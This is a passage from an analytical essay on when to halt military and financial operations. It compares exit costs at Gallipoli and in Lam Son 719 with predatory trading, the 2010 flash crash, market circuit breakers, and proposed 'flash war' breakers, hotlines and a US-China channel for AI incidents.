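In the last row, stopping is as bad as defeat, so any chance of success justifies going on. Earlier losses don't appear in the calculation because they are the same whatever the commander decides. The rule assumes the commander must either stop now or fight to the end. A commander who could stop next week with no worse consequences might reasonably continue for a few days to learn more, even at worse odds than the rule requires.

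Usually, though, stopping does more damage as an operation goes on. Suppose stopping means a loss of 10 before a force crosses a river and 60 afterwards. The commander puts the chance of success at 65% and crosses. The next day, bad news cuts the chance to 50%. Going on now has an expected value of −50, which is slightly better than losing 60 by stopping, so the commander is right to continue. If the news had come a day earlier, the commander should have stopped and lost only 10. It is therefore worth waiting for information just before a step that is hard to reverse.

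Commanders can also use a high exit cost as an excuse to continue. At a 50% chance of success, a commander only has to persuade the government that stopping would cost more than 50. If the true cost is 10, the government gives up 40 by agreeing. The commander is usually best placed to estimate the cost of a retreat, and can raise it by pushing troops further forward. Before the operation begins, the government should therefore get an estimate from people who will not be running it.

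### How rivals make selling more expensive

A fund can estimate its exit cost from how far its ordinary orders move prices. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Predatory Trading* (2005) explains why that estimate may be much too low in a crisis. In their model, a few large traders hold an asset that is hard to sell quickly. When one is forced to sell and the others know it, the others sell too, then buy back after the price has fallen.

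In their main example, two traders each hold 8 shares, the implied starting price is 116, and each share sold lowers the price by 1. If the first trader could sell secretly, the price would fall to 108 and the 8 shares would bring in 896, which is 32 less than their value at the starting price. But the second trader sells 8 shares at the same time, so the price falls to 100, the first trader gets only 864, and the shortfall doubles to 64. The second trader then buys 10 shares as the price recovers to 110, and ends up 32 better off than if they had kept their 8 shares and bought two more afterwards. The second trader would have preferred to sell first, but in this version of the model both can sell equally fast.

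Rivals can also create the need to sell, by pushing prices down until a fund's wealth falls to a level at which it has to sell. *Predatory Short Selling* (Brunnermeier, 2014) finds that short sellers may similarly be able to force banks and other financial institutions to sell investments when they are close to the leverage limits their lenders impose. If a firm is close enough to its limit, a forced sale is the only possible outcome. These results are theoretical, and real cases are hard to prove because a trader may have other reasons to sell. Business Week alleged that some counterparties of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) sold the same assets that the fund held and could not get out of.

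Competition limits the damage in markets. The more rivals there are, the sooner each tries to buy back ahead of the others, so the price falls less far below its eventual level. If the rivals have enough spare money, they start buying at once, which helps the seller. A retreating army gets no such help, because its enemy gains directly from making the retreat worse, and a second enemy would add to the danger.

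An exchange rate can fall suddenly without anyone planning an attack. A currency trader can leave a stop-loss order with a dealer, who sells once the rate falls to a set level. That sale may push the rate down to the level of the next order, and so on. In *Stop-Loss Orders and Price Cascades in Currency Markets*, Osler (2002) suspected that this process was at work in some very sudden moves, such as the dollar's 11% fall against the yen on 7 October 1998.

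Stop-loss orders tend to cluster near round numbers. Osler studied minute-by-minute quotes for the dollar against the mark, yen and pound from January 1996 to April 1998, and found that exchange rates moved unusually fast after reaching the levels where the orders cluster. The evidence is indirect, because Osler inferred when dealers carried out the orders, but market reports describe the same thing. One quoted in *Stop-Loss Orders and Price Cascades*, a later version of Osler's paper, describes a wave of selling as the dollar fell through 130.50 yen and another at 130. Once below 129.80, the dollar dropped to 129.40 within seconds. Funds with similar loss limits made one another's losses worse in much the same way in August 2007.

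### The evacuation that was supposed to be a massacre

In April 1915 British, Australian, New Zealand and French troops landed on Turkey's Gallipoli peninsula, hoping to open the sea route to Constantinople. By autumn they were still stuck close to the beaches. To leave, they would have to board boats within range of Turkish guns, and the last men ashore might have to hold off the Turkish army.

The forecasts differed widely. According to the Dominion's *When Gallipoli Was Evacuated* (1916), General Ian Hamilton, who commanded the campaign until October, estimated that leaving the beaches at Anzac and Suvla would result in 40,000 casualties. Other responsible officers expected to lose 15% of the force. Lord Kitchener, the war minister, visited in November and said that "we will just slip quietly away". General Birdwood was also confident, provided he had good weather and plenty of ships.

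Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs puts the two forces at 36,000 and 41,000 men before the final withdrawals. On those figures, a 15% loss would have been about 11,500 men, and Hamilton expected to lose more than half the total force. According to Anzac Portal's *Evacuation from Gallipoli 1915*, the Cabinet decided on 8 December to leave, after Kitchener had recommended it and ministers had discussed it at length. By then the troops had been through a severe blizzard.

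The troops left at night, a few thousand at a time, while the trenches were made to look as busy as usual. The last 20,000 men at each beach left on the nights of 18 and 19 December. Troops at Helles, on the southern tip, followed in January. According to a newspaper report, *The Dardanelles*, the prime minister, Asquith, told Parliament that no lives had been lost in either withdrawal. But Newcastle Museum's *Evacuation 1915* counts three reported deaths in the final stage at Anzac and Suvla.

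The frightening forecasts probably helped delay the decision. Lord Curzon, a Cabinet member, wrote a memorandum opposing withdrawal, in which he imagined a panicked crowd rushing for the boats under shellfire. But ministers also worried about British prestige and hoped that a new attack might succeed, so it is hard to say how many weeks of the delay were due to the forecasts.

The result also doesn't prove that the expected losses were close to zero. A storm or an alert Turkish sentry could have ruined the plan. If the chance of discovery was one in five, and discovery would have meant losing 20,000 men, the expected loss was 4,000 men, which is still only a tenth of Hamilton's figure.

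The losses from leaving also depended on how the troops left. They left secretly, the equivalent of selling secretly in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model. This was possible partly because General Charles Monro, Hamilton's successor, had started carrying out an evacuation plan before ministers decided. By sending men away gradually, the commanders also tested the forecast. If the first few thousand had come under heavy fire, they would have learned that leaving was dangerous while most of the force was still there to defend itself.

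With an opaque plan, a separate staff could estimate the cost of carrying out the fallback plan for each stage. If their estimates ranged from 10 to 60 on the earlier scale, a 55% chance of success would justify going on if the exit cost were 60 and stopping if it were 10. A better estimate of the exit cost would then be more useful than another forecast of the battle.

### A casualty ceiling in Laos

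On 8 February 1971, in Operation Lam Son 719, South Vietnamese troops crossed into Laos to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths that supplied North Vietnam's forces in the south. Their main objective was Tchepone, a road junction 42 km from the border. American aircraft supported them, but American law kept US ground troops out of Laos. More than 17,000 South Vietnamese soldiers eventually took part, against about 60,000 North Vietnamese.

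The advance stopped within days, less than halfway to Tchepone. The historian James Willbanks wrote for HistoryNet in 2014 that South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, flew to see the commander, General Lam, on 12 February. Thieu told Lam to be careful and to cancel the operation if casualties reached 3,000. Thieu faced an election that autumn, and the force included the Airborne Division, which protected him against a coup.

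If this account is right, Thieu set a loss limit only four days into the operation, but the evidence is second-hand. In *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger (1971), President Nixon's national security adviser, complained to the American ambassador in Saigon of "mystification and confusion" over the South Vietnamese withdrawal. An editors' note to the published message cites his memoirs, in which he wrote that he had learned of the 3,000 limit on 18 March, five weeks after Thieu gave the order. The CIA sent Kissinger a report on the withdrawal plans under a memorandum of the same date. He may have learned of the limit from that report, in which case he was relying on intelligence about Thieu and may never have seen an order.

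Other accounts neither confirm the ceiling nor rule it out. Webb and Poole's official American history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and The War in Vietnam 1971–1973* (2007), describes the operation in detail but doesn't mention a ceiling. It says Thieu halted the advance on 13 February, officially to consolidate positions and destroy captured supplies. Willbanks says the troops had already stopped on 11 February, before Thieu met Lam. If so, the ceiling cannot have caused the halt, but it might explain why the halt lasted until 3 March.

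American officials at the time did not seem to know of any limit. On 1 March General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam, reported that Thieu expected high casualties and would accept them. *Richard Nixon and Henry A. Kissinger on 10 March 1971*, a recording transcribed by Hughes, Matthews and Selverstone, shows that Kissinger could tell Nixon only that he thought the South Vietnamese wanted to leave. Two days later, Ambassador Bunker reported in *Backchannel Message From the Ambassador to Vietnam (Bunker) to the President’s Assistant* (1971) that Thieu had agreed to stay in Laos and rotate tired units. The main withdrawal began five days after that.

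Thieu may have bypassed the Americans. In a telephone call published by the State Department, General William Westmoreland, the US Army's chief of staff, told Kissinger that Thieu had taken over the operation and talked directly to field commanders. An order that Thieu gave in person might have left no written record. The ceiling is plausible, but it is too poorly documented to conclude that it ended the operation.

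Losses certainly exceeded 3,000. Willbanks counts 1,160 South Vietnamese killed, more than 4,000 wounded and over 200 missing, at least 5,360 in total. Texas Tech University gives 1,764 killed, at least 3,000 wounded and more than 2,500 missing. *Failure to Prepare* (Patton, 2018) counts over 1,900 killed and 7,700 wounded, including some Americans. Commanders also seem to have underreported casualties during the fighting. By 17 March Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, suspected that the true figure was much higher than the official one. A ceiling based on the reported figure would therefore have taken effect late.

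Thieu's troops reached Tchepone in early March, which let him claim a success, and he then ordered them home. By mid-March the North Vietnamese had gathered perhaps 45,000 troops for counterattacks, more than twice the South Vietnamese force in Laos. Webb and Poole describe an ambush on 19 March that left the road littered with wrecked vehicles. Troops abandoned artillery, and many had to walk to helicopter pickup points. American newspapers and television showed soldiers clinging to the helicopters' skids.

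Leaving in the middle of February would probably have led to much smaller losses, because the troops were closer to the border and the enemy was still bringing up reinforcements. Halting for almost three weeks kept the force in danger without getting it any closer to its objective. If Thieu could accept at most 3,000 losses in total, and he expected 1,500 of them during a retreat, he needed to order it when losses reached 1,500. He would also have had to lower that threshold as retreating grew more dangerous.

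### Whether to keep the limit secret

Like the Germans in 1943, the North Vietnamese could have aimed at a loss limit if they had known it. Texas Tech University puts North Vietnamese deaths at 19,000 or more. Such counts are unreliable, but North Vietnam was clearly willing to lose far more than 3,000 men to win. Suppose an enemy knows only that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 2,000 and 8,000 casualties. Inflicting 3,000 casualties then has a one-in-six chance of reaching it, compared with 100% if the enemy knows the limit is 3,000.

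Brunnermeier and Pedersen make a similar case against requiring funds to disclose too much. They cite industry guidelines under which large hedge funds should limit the detail in their reports so that rivals cannot trade against them. But LTCM's lenders suffered because they knew too little about the fund, so disclosing less is not always safer. A fund can give its lender or regulator details it withholds from rival traders, provided the lender is not also a rival.

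Keeping the limit secret doesn't help if opponents can guess it. Osler could find likely stop-loss levels without seeing anybody's orders because so many traders choose round numbers. An enemy would likewise try a figure like 3,000 casualties first. A headquarters could draw its limit at random from a range it considers reasonable, such as 2,600 to 3,400. It should also keep the figure out of the AI planning system. An enemy who had stolen the software could run the same simulations and work out any limit based on them, but could not reproduce a random draw made elsewhere.

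Keeping a limit from allies also causes problems. Kissinger complained that American officials had spent a week telling people to expect a slow withdrawal, only to learn that their ally was leaving quickly. The two governments also wanted different things. In February Nixon had said that the South Vietnamese must take whatever casualties were necessary to hold their ground, but most of the casualties were Thieu's soldiers. Thieu may have feared that the Americans would press him to raise his limit if they knew about it.

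A public time limit can cause trouble too. Moorer had begged his superiors not to set an end date for Lam Son 719 and announce it to Congress, as the administration had done for the attack on Cambodia a year earlier. The order to begin still set American support to expire on 5 April, although the White House did not intend to treat that date as a deadline. In March Thieu cited the coming loss of air support as a reason to leave Laos. American officials wondered whether this was a pretext and arranged to extend the support. Thieu had also announced at the start that the operation would be limited in time and area, and he later doubted whether his troops could go back into Laos once they had left.

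However, a secret limit is easier to ignore. If only the commander and one minister know the number, they can raise it together without anyone else noticing. A digital fingerprint, like the one that shows whether anyone has altered a trading program, offers a partial solution. The government writes down the limit, adds a long random string, and publishes the fingerprint of the whole text. After the war it releases the text, and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. Without the random string, an enemy could compute the fingerprint of every plausible limit and see which one matched.

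A fingerprint can expose a broken rule only after the event. To stop an offensive in time, someone outside the chain of command has to know the limit during the fighting and receive honest casualty figures. That could be a few ministers or legislators with their own staff. The government could publish their names and the dates of their reviews while keeping the limit secret. But if several operations stop at similar losses, the enemy will start to work out the limit, so the group would have to change it between operations.

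## Halting both sides at once

A commander who pauses an offensive gives the enemy time to bring up reserves, so pausing would be much less harmful if the enemy had to stop too. An exchange can make all its traders stop because its own computers match every buyer with a seller. Stopping rules depend on five conditions, and an authority with this power is probably the hardest of them to find in war.

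### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American share indices were already down on 6 May 2010 because of worries about European government debt. That afternoon they dropped another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the report on the crash by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

At 2:32 p.m. a large mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500. The company set its program to keep sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, but this time the program took 20 minutes.

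Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to trade very fast and rarely hold much for long. They soon began selling what they had bought and passing contracts rapidly back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. If volume doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, the program would raise its sales from 900 to 1,800, even if nobody new wanted to buy. By 2:45 the outstanding offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

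At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price had just fallen 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second, according to CME Group, which owns the exchange. After the pause the price steadied and then rose by more than 40 points, almost 4%. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so the recovery must have come from buyers returning.

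*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that during the pause traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades until it had set a new price by auction. This gave buyers a moment to react before the price moved again. One case can't show that prices would have kept falling without the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

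Individual shares fared worse. Many trading firms had automatic pauses that stopped their programs after a large price move so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but so many firms withdrew together that some shares had almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or less and some at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed. According to the official account, these separate pauses made things worse, although a single halt for everyone helped.

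The role of the high-frequency traders is still disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identified every account trading E-minis, and found that the 16 busiest high-frequency accounts followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. These traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while longer-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more than other longer-term investors wanted to buy. Slides for an earlier version, also called *The Flash Crash*, state flatly that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. But their normal pattern could still have done damage in an abnormal market, because they sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while the price was falling steeply.

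Even the role of the fund's program is disputed. The data company Nanex argued that the program never sold at whatever price buyers were offering, but a later study found that half of its orders did.

### Limits on single shares

The American market-wide breakers did not trigger on 6 May, because the index did not fall far enough. Within weeks the exchanges added a breaker for individual shares. If a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes on every American exchange. Regulators later extended the rule to more shares.

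A newer system, called limit up-limit down, blocks trades outside a price band but lets trading continue inside it. If the band around a $100 share is 5%, nobody can trade it for less than $95 or more than $105. The exchanges pause trading only if the price stays at the edge of the band. According to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*, more than 28% of the shares listed on the two main American exchanges had at least one such pause in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, compared with 1.4% in January.

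### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide breaker on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. Its thresholds were much lower and closer together than those that the SEC has approved for American exchanges:

| | United States | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| First halt | 7% fall: 15 minutes | 5% move: 15 minutes |
| Second halt | 13% fall: 15 minutes | 7% move: rest of the day |
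| Third halt | 20% fall: rest of the day | none |

On 4 January, the first trading day, the main index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. and trading halted for 15 minutes. By 1:33 the index was down 7%, and the market closed for the day. On 7 January the first halt came at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker from the next day. Its spokesman said the breaker was not the main cause of the slump but that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

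The expectation of a halt can make people sell. Suppose an investor needs to sell 1,000 shares and would normally sell half today and half tomorrow. If a halt looks likely within minutes, it is safer to sell all 1,000 now. When many investors do this, they push the index towards the threshold that triggers a halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The Chinese evidence mostly supports this theory. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, found that sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached a threshold, and that the demand to trade rose while the supply of offers did not. They found no such link in a comparison period before the breaker existed. However, neither ordinary volatility nor the chance that the next price would be lower rose near the threshold. Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects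 of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, did find that share prices tended to fall further, especially near the threshold that would close the market for the day. But *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the two thresholds.

The American evidence is more evenly divided. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) found that prices became more volatile as the market neared a halt. The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's own trade body, found that traders held back just before the four halts of March 2020. A market usually nears a halt because of bad news, so it is hard to separate fear of the halt from fear of the news.

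In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen advises regulators to set wider thresholds where prices normally swing more. If the typical daily swing is 1% and returns follow a bell curve, a market should almost never fall 5% in a day. If the typical swing is 2.5%, the market should finish at least 5% down about six times a year by chance, so a 5% breaker would repeatedly halt trading when nothing was wrong.

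### How a flash war might start

Scharre warned in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) that military systems reacting to each other at machine speed could cause a "flash war", and pointed out that battlefields have no circuit breakers. Suppose two countries' systems each answer every strike with 1.5 strikes, and each reply takes 30 seconds. If one side launches two strikes by mistake, the tenth reply, five minutes later, will be about 115 strikes. If each system answered every strike with 0.8 strikes instead, the exchange would die out after about ten strikes in total.

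Nobody has yet seen a flash war, and the danger of one depends on whether militaries let their systems respond without waiting for people. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* points out that most writing on AI and war focuses on such risks and neglects the advantages AI might offer in bargaining. Requiring human approval for each response would slow escalation, but automation bias could make that approval a weak check.

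The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes a circuit breaker for war. It was written by Brown (an American battalion commander), Gould (a mathematician), and Hamilton (a former bond trader and artilleryman). An international treaty would require every military AI system to contain the breaker. If a measure of escalation rose too fast, the breaker would pause or scale back offensive operations on all sides, including operations that use AI to advise commanders. Surveillance systems would stay on so that commanders could see what was happening.

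In their account, high-frequency traders were the primary drivers of the flash crash, which goes further than the official report. The proposal doesn't depend on that claim, because a spiral can start no matter which program triggers it. It depends much more on whether the circuit breaker would work between enemies.

### Whether anyone can measure escalation

A stock index is a single number calculated from public prices, and everyone sees the same one. Brown, Gould and Hamilton suggest measuring escalation by growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. They want the Pentagon's AI office to test such measures in simulations.

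The hard part is deciding how much each item should count. Suppose the measure adds 1 point for every 1,000 extra troops and 5 for every new type of weapon. Sending 20,000 reservists to guard bridges would add 20 points, while a cyberattack that blinded the enemy's warning satellites would add only 5, even though the cyberattack could be far more likely to start a nuclear war. Simulations could reveal such mistakes, but only if their builders already knew how leaders would react to each act.

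The two sides would also calculate different numbers, since each hides its own forces. If the threshold is 100 and one side calculates 95 while the other calculates 105, only one pauses. A count of something both can observe would work better. For instance, two countries could agree to pause after 20 missiles had crossed their border within ten minutes. Their radar counts would still differ sometimes, and the rule would miss cyberattacks.

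An approaching pause could also have a magnet effect. If the count had reached 18, a commander who planned to fire 60 missiles over three days might fire them all at once, because the targets could move during the pause. Brown, Gould and Hamilton do not address this danger. The Chinese experience suggests that a short pause would tempt commanders less than a long one, and that the threshold should be well above the level of routine clashes. Keeping the exact threshold secret would not help, because both sides' systems would have to contain it.

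### Whether both sides would stop

Brown, Gould and Hamilton accept that no one controls a battlefield as an exchange controls its market, so they want the circuit breaker built into each side's weapons and planning software. They cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent for a treaty.

By 2023 that organisation's inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons that member countries had declared, but its investigators also concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Software would be harder to police than shells and factories. An inspector could use a digital fingerprint to check that a drone contained the approved program, but the drone's owner could load another one after the inspection. Few militaries would give a rival's inspectors any access to their targeting software.

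Even a government that wanted peace might be afraid to pause. Suppose each side values a joint pause at 0 and continued fighting at −40. If only one side pauses, it gets −50 and the other gets 30. Each side then does better by continuing to fight, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Brown, Gould and Hamilton use to explain why AI systems might escalate. It applies equally to their remedy.

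Working sensors could change those values. If each side can detect an attack and resume firing within a minute, cheating might be worth only −5, because it restarts the war for a brief advantage. The side that paused would get −45 instead of −50. Pausing is then the better choice for a government that thinks the other side is more likely than not to pause. Leaving surveillance on may therefore be the most useful part of the proposal. It would not be enough if the first minute of a surprise attack could destroy the sensors or the weapons needed to fire back.

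### Whether a pause rewards the attacker

A pause can freeze an unfair result. Suppose an attacker lands on an island at dawn and controls it by noon. At 1 p.m. the defender counterattacks, and the sudden rise in fighting triggers the breaker. The attacker can use the pause to dig in, and nobody can cancel the landing the way the exchanges could cancel the worst trades of the flash crash.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton recognise that an aggressor might stay below the threshold until it had what it wanted. They reply that designers could make the measure sensitive to subtler kinds of aggression, and that the rules could allow defenders to respond in proportion. They also argue that preventing a much larger war would be worth it even if a defender suffered some tactical defeats.

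A more sensitive measure would catch more aggression but also cause more false alarms, as China's low threshold may have done. The exception for defenders is a bigger problem, because in most wars both sides claim to be defending themselves. Somebody would have to decide for the software who attacked first, and a missile strike would be over long before the UN Security Council finished debating the question.

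Their last reply is more persuasive if the larger war would be nuclear. But the country that accepts the defeat may not be the one the larger war would threaten most. Their examples of sudden crises are Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, on the border between Poland and Lithuania, and Chinese paratroopers heading for Taiwan. People in Poland, Lithuania and Taiwan have little reason to accept a rule that might stop their counterattack in its first hour.

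A pause can help the defender, for example when the landing force has supplies for only two days and the defender has reinforcements on the way. But each side can often guess who would gain, and the side that expected to lose from the pause would have the strongest reason to disable its breaker.

### Hotlines and the rules for ships

Existing arrangements are much more modest. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline to carry written text between their capitals in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when important messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, American leaders used it to explain that aircraft flying towards the fighting were going to help a damaged American ship.

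A hotline can stop a war that would begin with a misunderstanding, but only if leaders have time to write, read and believe a message. An exchange that is over in five minutes doesn't give them that time. The other side also has to answer, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet governments signed in 1972, works before a crisis begins. Their warships had been harassing each other in dangerous ways, such as cutting across each other's paths and pointing guns at passing ships. The agreement told captains to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks. It also gave the two navies a way to exchange complaints, which they met every year to review.

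The agreement could not halt a battle, and it did not end every confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. But the agreement didn't require anyone to measure escalation or inspect equipment, because a captain could see where another ship's guns were pointing. Like limit up-limit down, it prohibits particular dangerous acts and lets everything else continue.

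Similar rules would suit autonomous ships and drones. Two countries could agree that their drones will stay at least 5 km from each other's warships and never aim a targeting radar at them. Each country could write the rule into its own software, and the other could check compliance by radar. The rule would prevent some mistakes that might start a spiral of escalation, but it would do nothing once the shooting had begun.

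### The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for AI incidents. Their statements are worded almost identically, but the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. As of 12 November, the two countries were still developing the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

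The channel could be useful when one country's AI system does something its government did not intend. Suppose a software fault sends 50 Chinese drones towards an American base. American officers at first think there is a 30% chance that it is an accident. China then sends a message saying it is. If China would send that message in 95% of accidents, but also in half of real attacks as a trick, the officers should raise their estimate only to about 45%.

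Suppose the drones also turn around within five minutes, which would happen in 90% of accidents but only 2% of attacks. Seeing this raises the chance that this is an accident from 30% to about 95%, even without the message. The channel would therefore be much more useful if the two governments agreed beforehand on actions each could check, such as turning back, switching off targeting radars or landing at a named airfield. A country that had lost control of its drones might be unable to do any of these, but could at least send their positions so the other side could shoot them down.

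Trust will also take time. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe talks between rivals who accuse each other of bad faith. American complaints of AI theft are among the obstacles. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before they need the line. Regular test messages about minor faults would help, because officers would learn what a truthful report looks like.

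### What one side can do alone

A country can also slow a spiral without an agreement by limiting its own software. In the earlier example, each side answered every strike with 1.5 strikes. If one country limits its automatic reply to one strike for every two it receives, each full round multiplies the number of strikes by 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, and the exchange dies out. Starting with 4 incoming strikes, that country would suffer about 16 in total and launch about 8.

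A country under this limit would suffer twice as many strikes as it launches, which is a serious drawback, and the limit would not stop an enemy carrying out a planned attack. A human commander would therefore need the power to lift it, perhaps after checking that the strikes were still coming and that nobody had answered the hotline. Trading firms that paused alone in 2010 left the market without buyers, but a country that limits its replies gives the other side's software less to react to.
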